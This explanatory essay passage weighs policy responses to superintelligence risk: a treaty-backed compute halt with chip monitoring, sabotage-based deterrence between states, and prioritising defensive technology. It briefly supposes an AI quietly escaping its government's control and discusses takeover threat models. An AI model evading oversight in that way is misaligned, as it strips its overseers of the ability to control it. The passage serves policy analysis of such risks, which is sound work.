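The most direct response is to stop increasing AI capability. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Such proposals generally start with the United States and China, and combine limits on large training runs with a ban on research that would get around those limits. Inspectors would track advanced AI chips, which are hard to make and come from few factories. People could keep using existing AI.

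How well this works depends on how many chips a country can hide. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might be safest to forbid owning more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. The table assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Unmonitored chips | Time to do 10²⁶ operations | Time if training becomes ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 990 years | 99 years |
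| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 29 days |

A strict limit would still work even if training became far more efficient, but inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be much easier to find because of the electricity it uses, but a limit that high would soon stop working.

backslashN considered Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power, and another commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long as its supporters had hoped. Nesov was less worried, because the most dangerous abilities may still take much more computing power than most Claude models did.

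The strongest objection to a halt is that it could give the lead to whoever breaks it. If the most careful developers stopped and a secret military project carried on, less trustworthy people might build the same superintelligence. A halt could also create the kind of computing overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described, if factories kept making chips that nobody was allowed to use for training. Supporters can answer that a secret project with few chips and no open research community would move slowly, but this is persuasive only if inspections start early, while the necessary clusters are still large.

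### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from an open bid for superintelligence, even if it didn't trust the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

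Nuclear deterrence relies on a state being able to strike back after an attack. Sabotage has to happen before a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, because a state that waited until then would have lost the means to respond. This fits the case for early checks well. Sabotage also partly answers the worry about restraint, because the states that have fallen behind hold the leader back.

But they would have to recognise a bid for superintelligence in time, and that is the plan's biggest weakness. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a dangerous training run looks much like any other. Suppose that one large run in 50 is a real bid for dominance. If spies correctly identify 90 per cent of the real bids and raise a false alarm over 5 per cent of ordinary runs, the chance that an alarm is real is

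0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 27 per cent.

Nearly three-quarters of attacks would then hit a harmless project, and any of them might start a war. Better algorithms would give spies even less to see, and a state that feared sabotage could bury its data centres or spread them out. The plan is also aimed at governments, so it would do nothing about an AI that had quietly escaped its own government's control, unless a rival happened to notice.

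### Defensive technology first

A less confrontational idea is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom has long argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defence. Its supporters would fund faster vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software mathematically proven to be secure. These would make a technological lead less useful to any attacker, human or AI, and would also help against some of Nielsen's recipes.

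A country can start building defences without waiting for a treaty, and good defences benefit it even if its rivals do nothing. Restraint has neither advantage. AI could also do much of the work, as it already does in finding software flaws.

People can't build a specific defence against a weapon nobody has imagined, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use one. Defences also take time to install, as the backlog of unrepaired software flaws shows, and an attacker can choose a place that doesn't have them yet. Many of the AI systems that would invent the defences could invent weapons just as well. Training a more capable model advances AI capability even if the purpose is to design vaccines, so this approach needs some limit on capability while people put the defences in place.
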